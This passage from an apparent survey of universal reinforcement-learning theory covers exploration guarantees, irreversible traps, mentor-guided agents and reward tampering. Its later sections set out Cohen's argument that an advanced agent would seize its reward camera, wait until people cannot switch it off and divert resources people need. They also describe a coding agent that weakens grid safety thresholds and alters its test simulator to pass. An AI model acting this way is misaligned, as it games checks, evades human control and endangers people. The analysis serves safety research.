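The first limit keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it afresh at every step. For a three-step expedition, the chance is at most 1/36 at each step, or about 1 in 47,000 for the whole expedition (unless another rule picks the same actions). Choosing afresh is how Inq gets around the theorem about deterministic policies, though it looks wasteful. Inq's value stays high because it is always likely to abandon the expedition.

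Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. If expeditions of some length kept offering substantial information gain, Inq would have a fixed chance of completing each one, and its expected total gain would be infinite, which is impossible because the prior has finite entropy. All the gains must therefore shrink to zero, and the exploration probabilities shrink with them. The mixture's predictions over any fixed number of steps then become accurate for every course of action, so the Bayes-optimal action is nearly the best one, and Inq almost always takes it. Inq's chance of trying the door depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so, rather than on its age, as it would under a fixed timetable.

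Besides prior support, the proof needs a finite-entropy prior and a bounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues obtain the finite-entropy prior by penalising complex programs slightly more than AIXI does. Geometric discounting is one way to keep the horizon bounded. If the horizon kept growing, it might grow faster than the agent could learn about more distant consequences. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in it, although Inq becomes computable if the class is finite.

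The proof gives no useful estimate of when Inq's exploration will become rare. For 1,000 equally likely candidates and $\eta = 1$, it implies that Inq has more than a 1% chance of starting a three-step expedition on at most about two trillion steps, on average.

Engineers could use the same measure to check whether another agent has stopped exploring too soon. After the Bayes-optimal agent switches to Left, its prediction record looks perfect, but the expected information gain from Right stays at 0.098 nats per press forever. The check fails for possibilities that the prior almost excludes. If the agent gives probability $2^{-100}$ to an untried lever being good and is otherwise sure that it is disastrous, the expected information gain from pulling it is about $5\times10^{-29}$ nats. BayesExp would not explore the lever until its threshold fell below that.

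### Acting on the most hopeful model

An optimistic agent needs no separate exploration rule. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, define one for a finite class of deterministic environments:

1. Among the candidates that are consistent with the history, choose the one in which the highest value is attainable.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that candidate until an observation or reward contradicts it.
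3. Discard every contradicted candidate and choose again.

Because the class is finite, candidates can be contradicted only finitely many times, so the agent eventually adopts one that is never contradicted. That candidate correctly predicts the rewards the agent gets. When the agent adopted it, its predicted value was also at least as high as that of any other remaining candidate, including the true environment. The agent therefore gets at least the best value achievable in the true environment, even if it holds a false belief about actions it no longer takes.

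This argument also gives an explicit bound, which is rare in this field. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ at no more than $|\mathcal{M}|\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 3,000 steps. These steps can occur late, since a contradiction may occur at any time.

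In stochastic environments, observations rarely contradict a candidate outright. Sunehag and Hutter instead discard a candidate once the probability it assigned to the history falls below $z$ times the highest probability any candidate assigned to it. The agent's performance then eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum, unless the agent has discarded the true environment. The probability of that is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, which is below 1% for 100 candidates and $z = 0.0001$.

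These proofs rely on the class of environments being finite. The class of all computable environments contains infinitely many candidates, such as the $\nu_k$ above, that predict high reward and have not been ruled out, so an optimistic agent could keep testing them forever.

The lever example from the discussion of dogmatic priors shows how these agents differ. A Bayes-optimal agent that gives ruin a probability of 0.9 never pulls the new lever. The other four agents eventually pull it, even if it brings ruin. The optimist pulls it at once. A Thompson sampler pulls it on one draw in ten, and BayesExp pulls it when its threshold falls below 0.325 nats. Inq has a constant chance of pulling it at each step until it does.

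### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces AIXI's search through future actions with self-prediction. It learns a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies that might describe its own behaviour. It evaluates each action by predicting what would follow if it took that action and then behaved as its policy mixture predicts. It picks the action with the highest predicted value, and as its choices improve, the behaviour it predicts improves too.

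*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's value under suitable assumptions, but still needs enough exploration to learn a correct model. According to Kim and Lee, Cole Wyeth observed in 2025 that the original convergence proof relied on unjustified assumptions, including one called off-policy sensibility. To avoid these assumptions, Kim and Lee make Self-AIXI choose at random with a small constant probability. They prove that this version is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, provided that the two mixtures contain the true environment and the agent's own policy.

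They use the same method for AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, their model-free agent. AIQI drops the environment mixture as well. It predicts only its *return*, the discounted total of the rewards it will actually receive:

1. For each available action, predict the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded to one of $M$ levels, with a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest predicted return.
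3. With probability $\tau$, take an action at random.

The agent learns each return only $H$ steps later, so AIQI uses $N$ separate mixtures in rotation. Each mixture handles every $N$-th step, so the earlier returns it learns from are complete by the time its turn comes. For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the theorem allows one random choice in 2,000 steps and requires $M = 2{,}000$, $H = 73$ and $N = 117$.

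The proof first shows that the mixtures' predictions merge with the truth, including for every action available at each step, because AIQI never stops trying them all. Second, with accurate predictions, AIQI almost always picks the best action, given how it will behave later. Third, if no single change of action would help much at any step along an optimal path, then following the whole path can't help much either. The total gap has five sources, which the proof limits to 0.01 each: rounding, rewards beyond the horizon, random actions, prediction errors, and the end of the path that the argument doesn't reach.

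Random exploration is an inefficient way to cover long paths. For these settings, the proof applies only when the largest error in the probabilities of future events falls below about $10^{-162}$. Since this is only a sufficient condition, AIQI might do well much earlier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

AIQI's constant exploration rate solves the problem of the rarely open door, since the agent has the same chance of trying the door each time it opens. But AIQI never stops making random moves, so it achieves only $\varepsilon$-optimality, while Inq achieves full optimality.

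### Do the guarantees belong to model-based agents?

The asymptotic guarantees for both model-based and model-free agents depend on a hypothesis class that contains the truth and on exploration that never permanently rules anything out. An explicit world model isn't enough for such a guarantee, since AIXI plans as well as possible with one and still fails. Nor is it necessary, since AIQI has a guarantee without one, although all earlier agents with such proofs were model-based.

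AIQI's guarantees don't extend to the model-free methods that engineers use. AIQI is a Bayesian learner with a vast hypothesis class, and its assumption is in one respect harder to meet than AIXI's, because the class must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, and that policy depends on AIQI's predictions. This is a grain of truth problem even when no other agent is present, and Kim and Lee solve it with reflective oracles. A neural network that estimates values from recent experience satisfies none of these conditions by default.

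A model still has some advantages. If any policy could learn to act optimally from another agent's history, AIXI does, whereas AIQI may not. An environment model also lets an agent work out which experiment would reveal the most about its surroundings. AIQI explores without regard to what it would learn, and Kim and Lee suggest information-seeking exploration as future work. The fact that a practical system is model-based establishes little by itself. The exploration rule matters more, and many practical systems stop exploring when training ends.

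Every result in the table assumes prior support.

| Agent | Notion reached | Environment class | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Neither strong nor weak optimality, nor optimality in mean | All computable | Fails for every prior |
| First consistent model with random bursts | Weak | Deterministic computable | Geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | In mean; not strong | Any countable class | None |
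| BayesExp | Weak | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | Strong | All computable, including stochastic | Bounded horizon; finite-entropy prior |
| Optimist, deterministic case | Exactly optimal after some finite time | Finite, deterministic | Geometric discounting |
| Optimist, stochastic case | Within any margin eventually, with probability at least $1-z(\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert-1)$ | Finite, stochastic | Geometric discounting |
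| Self-AIXI with random actions | Strong $\varepsilon$-optimality | Any countable class | Policy class contains the agent's own policy; geometric discounting |
| AIQI | Strong $\varepsilon$-optimality | Any class for which the grain of truth holds | Predictor class contains the agent's true returns; geometric or faster discounting |

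## When mistakes cannot be undone

A Bayes-optimal agent that is nearly sure a new lever would cause disaster won't pull it, but Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all eventually will. Cohen and colleagues proved that a cleverer exploration method cannot avoid this problem. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and keeps getting chances to cause some disaster, then under one further assumption it will either cause the disaster or lose the ability to.

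### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem is about events that are *accessible infinitely often*. An event has this property if some situation recurs forever, and a computable plan, followed for $k$ steps from that situation, would bring about the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The numbers $k$ and $\varepsilon$ stay the same each time, and a program must be able to tell from the history whether the agent is in the situation. For example, a warehouse robot might pass the top of a staircase every day, where three steps forward ($k = 3$) would have a 1% chance of wrecking it ($\varepsilon = 0.01$).

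The further assumption, called No Heaven, is that

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

so the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth, the value never exceeds 0.941. The assumption excludes only the case in which the agent already gets almost everything it could get, and so could stop exploring at no cost.

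Under No Heaven, any event either happens or stops being accessible infinitely often, with probability 1, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. For the staircase, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the robot takes the three steps forward only finitely many times, say twice.
2. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot takes the three steps a third time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. It is computable, because its program needs only the real environment's program, the plan, a test for being at the top of the stairs, and a counter.
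3. The robot's experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one, whenever the robot is one step short of a third run, finishing the run has value 1, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by a margin. A strongly optimal agent can pass up such a chance only finitely often.
4. The robot also keeps getting that far. It returns to the stairs infinitely often, so the argument for a one-step plan shows that it takes the first step infinitely often. The same argument then covers the first two steps, and then all three.
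5. Each completed run has at least a 1% chance of wrecking the robot. Its chance of surviving $N$ separate runs is at most $0.99^N$, which is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 runs and goes to zero.

The result holds for any event, such as an injury to a bystander that does not affect the reward. It also holds for every formal definition of destruction, so there is no need to choose one.

The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent. The event must either happen or stop being *regularly* accessible, meaning that situations where it is accessible do not take up a lasting fraction of the agent's time. A weakly optimal robot that passes the stairs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could therefore leave them alone.

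Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. The term suits an advanced agent in the real world, which would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself, but it would not suit a chess program. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient some capacity for self-harm. However, "inaccessible" is weaker than "impossible". If somebody kept improving the handrail so that the chance of a wreck shrank towards zero without reaching it, the wreck would count as inaccessible and might never happen.

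According to Cohen and colleagues, the three agents above try everything even where No Heaven fails. AIQI, the model-free agent, does so for the simpler reason that it sometimes acts at random. If it has two actions and a 1 in 2,000 chance of choosing at random at each step, it always has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of taking either action. Any three-step sequence of actions therefore has at least a 1 in 64 billion chance each time the situation recurs.

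That figure also shows that the theorem gives little information about timing. A robot with a ten-year working life might never try the stairs. The theorem rules out a proof that an agent is both asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and permanently safe in a dangerous one.

In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the result, a reader objected that the agent has to prepare for universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. People, the reader said, know the laws won't change, and explore by trying new foods with a fair idea of what to expect. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure about physics, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reader has a point about the proof, which needs a model class broad enough to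 include a world where falling downstairs leads to permanent bliss. To exclude such worlds, a designer must know in advance which untried actions are not worth trying.

### Assuming that every mistake can be repaired

Most of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover. Leike and colleagues state the assumption for general environments. An environment $\mu$ is *recoverable* if

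$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The first term is the best value still attainable at step $t$, on average, after acting optimally from the start. The second is the best value attainable after following some other policy $\pi$ until then. Even after the worst possible start, switching to the best policy must recover nearly all the value once $t$ is large.

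Recoverability links asymptotic optimality to regret. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean eventually does about as well as possible from its own history. In a recoverable environment, that is about as well as it could have done after a perfect start. Its regret, measured in undiscounted reward, is then sublinear if the discounting meets three conditions: every step has some weight, the weights never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If some steps had no weight, the agent could act badly in them without losing any discounted value. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, exploration could take up a fixed share of its life.

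The recoverability assumption is demanding under geometric discounting because, as Leike and colleagues point out, recovery would have to become ever faster. Suppose the worst mistake is followed by ten steps without reward, after which the agent can get the maximum again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value after such a mistake is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, whether it happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The loss never shrinks, so even this forgiving environment is not recoverable.

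They suggest giving step $t$ the weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ instead, which makes the horizon grow roughly like $\sqrt t$. The same mistake then reduces the value by about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. With a growing horizon, every finite-state environment in which some policy leads from each state to every other is recoverable, even if the agent can't observe the state fully. Inq's proof doesn't apply with these weights because it requires a bounded horizon. The proof for Thompson sampling does apply, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in all such environments that belong to its model class.

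A simulator that restarts after every episode fits the assumption well, since a mistake can ruin at most the rest of that episode. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives surgery, rescue work and spacecraft control as cases that don't fit, unless a simulation captures every relevant detail of the physical world. Kosoy also warns about regret bounds for "episodic" learning that involve no actual reset. Some of them compare the agent in each episode with the best policy starting from wherever the agent ended the previous episode. An agent that falls into a trap in the first episode can then have sublinear regret, because the comparison policy also starts in the trap in every later episode. It is therefore worth checking where the comparison policy starts before relying on a regret bound.

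### The case for Bayes-optimality

A reader of Cohen's post suggested that if asymptotic optimality drives agents into traps, one could drop it and require only Bayes-optimality. Cohen and colleagues themselves regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable, given their theorem.

Cohen replied to the reader that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal therefore gives little idea of how much it will explore or learn. Cohen agreed that such an agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it strikes the right balance.

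In the lever example, an agent that never pulls the new lever and one that pulls it at once can both be Bayes-optimal. If the lever does bring ruin, the first agent is safe only because it has a different prior. Safe exploration by a Bayes-optimal agent therefore depends on the choice of prior, and somebody still has to supply the knowledge of the dangers.

Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, somebody already has this knowledge. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a prior, which is a reason to let the person act while the agent watches. Cohen calls this *parenting*, after the way parents make a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, some outside guidance is unavoidable in fully general environments.

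### Mentee

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, never explores by itself. It either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets a mentor choose, as the short-sighted agent of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* also does. Mentee keeps one posterior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following, and updates the second only when the mentor acts. The probability that it defers at a given step is

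$$\beta(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant. The weights add up to 1, so Mentee always defers if every possible bout of mentoring promises enough information. If every bout promised only 0.01 nats and $\eta$ were 1, it would defer on about one step in 155. The design follows Inq's, except that the mentor carries out the exploring.

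Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value in the limit at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes a bounded horizon and finite-entropy priors that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. As in Inq's proof, the expected information gain goes to zero. By then Mentee accurately predicts what would happen if the mentor took over, and it would imitate the mentor if it expected more reward from doing so.

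An agent that deferred at every step would trivially match the mentor, but it would use up the mentor's time and have no chance of doing better. The theorem's advantage is that supervision fades over time. Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still generalise badly and destroy itself while taking what it believes to be the best action. The guarantee would still hold, because, like asymptotic optimality, it concerns only performance from the agent's present position onward.

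They tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Dispensers were always at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave any agent that entered it a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The agents began by assigning equal probabilities to each cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead by sampling. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

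Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. The first three, which are asymptotically optimal, explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points, and its rate of deferring declined slowly.

With these rewards, the comparison between agents mostly measures whether they fall into a trap. One permanently trapped run out of 20 would make the average reward per step negative, even if the other 19 earned the most a dispenser can give. The setting also suited Mentee, since the mentor never made a fatal error and Mentee's candidate policies included the mentor's. Mentee beat a mentor who knew nothing about where the rewards were, which is a more informative result. It learned from the mentor which places were safe and planned the rest itself.

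Another approach is to let a person veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this preferable if the person can recognise every danger. They doubt that a person can do so in complex environments, where a mentor may never carry out a lethal sequence of actions simply because it is elaborate and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent begins it.

### Delegating whenever an action might be a trap

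The guarantee for Kosoy's *delegative* agent covers losses from traps. Regret is measured from the agent's first step against the optimal policy, not the advisor's. The guarantee assumes a Markov environment with finitely many states and actions, and a finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must have a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. When all actions are harmless, even an advisor who acts at random meets these conditions, so copying the advisor is not enough for low regret.

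The agent works as follows:

1. Divide time into intervals. At the start of each, draw a hypothesis and adopt its optimal policy, as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it in the present state according to every hypothesis still in play. If so, take it. Otherwise, let the advisor act.
3. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. If the drawn hypothesis is among them, take any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegate when none does.

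This agent can trust an action it has never seen the mentor take in the same state, provided that the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues describe the rule more strictly, saying that the agent takes only actions it has already seen the mentor take in that state.

The threshold adds a risk that the agent will discard the true hypothesis. With ten equally likely hypotheses and $\eta = 0.001$, the chance of that is at most 1%.

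If the designer tunes the interval and the threshold to the discount factor, regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Moving from $\gamma = 0.99$ to $\gamma = 0.999999$ makes the agent's planning horizon about 10,000 times longer. The regret bound falls by a factor of ten, while the total number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

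The regret bound also grows like $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and $\gamma = 0.999999$, the factors that depend on $N$ and $\gamma$ multiply to 1, the largest regret possible, before including the bound's other terms and an unspecified constant. A practical system would need far more than ten hypotheses.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A newer line of work replaces the Bayesian posterior with a measure of similarity. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each step's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that if an action the mentor chose in one situation is taken in another, its payoff is lower than that of the mentor's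 own choice there by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. They proved that if an agent asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a mentor who is never at risk. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets which action is safe in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, $L = 1$, and only 100 questions, so the agent has to guess in almost every section. Each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, but about half a million of them reduce the agent's chance of survival to around 1 in 270,000.

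The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary online prediction. It then mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Both its total excess risk and its rate of asking go to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

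Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in Markov environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret by comparing two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided accumulates regret at every later step. For states described by $n$ numbers, the regret and the number of questions the agent asks over $T$ steps are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

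| Numbers describing the state | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible but not that it is practical. They suggest that a stock of earlier demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably. They also note that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations flawlessly, and no one knows how to do that. Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, never from reward, its guarantee extends only to the mentor's level of performance, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum.

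Mentors may be expensive or absent. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain instead of asking. At each step it sees a situation and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that similar situations bring similar rewards and that the policy works well in one known situation. An agent that acts on the first step regardless of what it sees can have infinite expected regret, because the loss on that step may have no finite average. If every situation is far from the known one, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, since it can't learn anything without risking disaster.

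Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows harm. Its regret is sublinear when situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, though the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The algorithm works only if doing nothing is always safe. That may be true of a program that can decline to approve a loan, but an autopilot in mid-flight cannot safely do nothing.

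## What the agent comes to pursue as it learns

The optimality theorems treat reward as a number the agent receives. They guarantee that the agent becomes good at making that number high, but not that a high number will still mean what people intended. None of the core assumptions that Genewein and colleagues list for AIXI concerns what the reward stands for.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a reward button when there is an apricot on a plate. The trainer intends serving real apricots to be the only effective way to earn the reward, but a capable agent might also make fake apricots, take over the button, or change how a button press registers as a percept. Suppose serving real apricots has a value of 0.6 and taking over the button, which is quick, has a value near 1. An agent that serves apricots forever has a permanent gap of nearly 0.4, so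 it is not asymptotically optimal in any of the senses defined earlier. If an optimality theorem covers this environment, it implies the agent will eventually take over the button, find an equally rewarding alternative, or lose the chance to do either.

### A faithful optimiser of the wrong objective

Even a signal that nobody can touch may reward the wrong things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy $\hat r$ for the designer's true reward $r^*$. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^{\dagger}$, which is no higher than the best a policy chosen in complete ignorance could achieve on average. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

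$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,q\big).$$

Here $p$ is the largest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number $q$ is slightly above the expected true reward from maximising a reward function chosen without any knowledge of what people want. The last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities $V^{\dagger}$ and $q$.

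With $V^{\dagger}=0.5$, $q=0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive because they assume far more extreme values. They suggest that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a *safe* outcome, which is far smaller if safe outcomes are not extremely rare. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version relaxes this assumption for groups of similar outcomes.

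Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent does this harm because it is competent; an agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the ignorant baseline if something limits how hard the agent optimises, such as a penalty for leaving a baseline policy. An agent with such a limit would not be asymptotically optimal.

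### Why a good learner might take control of its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent has a reason to interfere with its reward even if the designer's measure is perfect. Their thought experiment has a magic box that correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, Cohen sets out six premises:

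1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gives up some reward now for information that is worth more later.
3. Its prior does not overwhelmingly favour "reward is the number on the box" over "reward is the number the camera sees".
4. An experiment that distinguishes the two costs little compared with the reward at stake.
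5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of the signal.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The agent therefore tests the two hypotheses, learns that the camera determines its reward, and secures control of the camera's input. Cohen expects it to use all the energy it can get for this, including energy that people need to grow food.

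Two steps of the argument are mathematical. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged however much data the agent collects. When something does come between them, the box hypothesis predicts the wrong reward and loses its weight.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of AIXI by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and maximises expected reward. For any system people might build, these premises are predictions, and Cohen has designed an agent to violate premise 2. Premises 3 to 6 are judgments about priors and about the world. The argument doesn't need premises 2 to 4 if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The theorem about irreversible mistakes implies that such an agent will eventually cover the camera if its value stays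 below the maximum and it keeps getting chances to do so, however unlikely it thought the camera hypothesis was.

### Two hypotheses and a card

Suppose the agent's ordinary work keeps the box at 0.6, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability $p$. To test it, the agent spends one step writing "1" on a card, with no reward for that step, and then holds the card in front of the camera. Under the box hypothesis its reward is still 0.6, and it goes back to work. Under the camera hypothesis its reward is 1 for as long as the card stays there. If nobody interferes, the value of testing is

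$$\gamma\big[p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0.6\big]=\gamma\,(0.6+0.4p),$$

compared with 0.6 for never testing. The agent runs the test if $p$ is above $1.5(1-\gamma)/\gamma$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Smallest $p$ that makes the test worthwhile | Choice if $p$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.7% | Keep working |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | Keep working |
| 0.999 | 0.15% | Test |
| 0.9999 | 0.015% | Test |

Even a million steps of honest work would leave $p$ at 1%. If the agent looks at the card once, $p$ rises to 100%, and covering the camera is then worth 1 while working is worth 0.6.

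Cohen exempts chess programs because premise 3 doesn't hold for them. "Reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than "a computer on planet Earth is simulating a chess game and passing on the result". If the second takes 50 more bits to describe, $p$ is about $10^{-15}$, and the test is worthwhile only for an agent that plans more than a quadrillion steps ahead. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras for its work can represent the camera hypothesis with few extra bits.

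One interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the camera hypothesis would survive in an amended form, such as "reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the cancel button". Enough amendments might make it too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

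If people respond by switching the agent off $n$ steps after it covers the camera, covering it is worth only $1-\gamma^n$. This exceeds 0.6 only if $n$ is at least 916 when $\gamma=0.999$, or at least 9 when $\gamma=0.9$. A patient agent therefore has reason to wait until nobody can stop it. Cohen doubts that less capable agents will give a warning by tampering in small, visible ways. A short-sighted agent might tamper openly, but it has little reason to give up immediate reward for experiments or to pursue lasting power, and Cohen's boxed design relies on the agent caring only about the current episode.

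An agent could tamper with more than a camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that rewrite the program that computes their reward or corrupt the human feedback used to train that program. It cites a physical precedent from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner used an electrode to directly stimulate the pleasure center in rats' brains.

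### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a neural network trained on reward might not. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward will not become the main thing that deep reinforcement learning agents value for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may be directed at something else. Similarly, a person can predict that a drug would feel better than anything they have known and still refuse it.

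Cohen replies that, in varied environments, an agent has to keep learning what counts as success. He imagines an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He thinks critics who say a chess program "just wants to win" are describing what he calls an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about reward.

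Evolution is an obvious counterexample, since it selected people for reproductive success and few people pursue that deliberately. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only through real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved in response to them, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could test a policy in advance on simulated situations of that kind.

This reply is reasonable for agents that keep receiving reward while they work, but weaker for a system whose training has ended. Suppose an agent learns a game in which the star it must reach is always at the right-hand edge. If the star later appears on the left, an agent that still sees its reward can try one hypothesis and correct itself, but an agent that sees no reward can't tell whether it was supposed to reach the star or the edge. It also can't run Cohen's test. Its behavior then depends on which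 aim training favored, and none of the theorems about ideal agents determines which aim that is.

### Reward as a message

In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, said it believed that long-horizon agents which keep learning by reinforcement converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. A commenter on the announcement agreed that one can define a sequence of agents that does this, but saw little reason to expect it of systems trained by popular methods. The commenter argued that in practice, reward is meant to convey what behavior developers want. Reward has no such purpose in the problem AIXI solves, so it is unsurprising that such agents end up ignoring the intended message. Developers have settled on pretraining followed by episodic reinforcement learning with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes are easier to judge, and pretraining may make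 it easier to predict how the system will generalise. The commenter expects developers to broaden this approach only in ways that still let them use reward to convey what they want.

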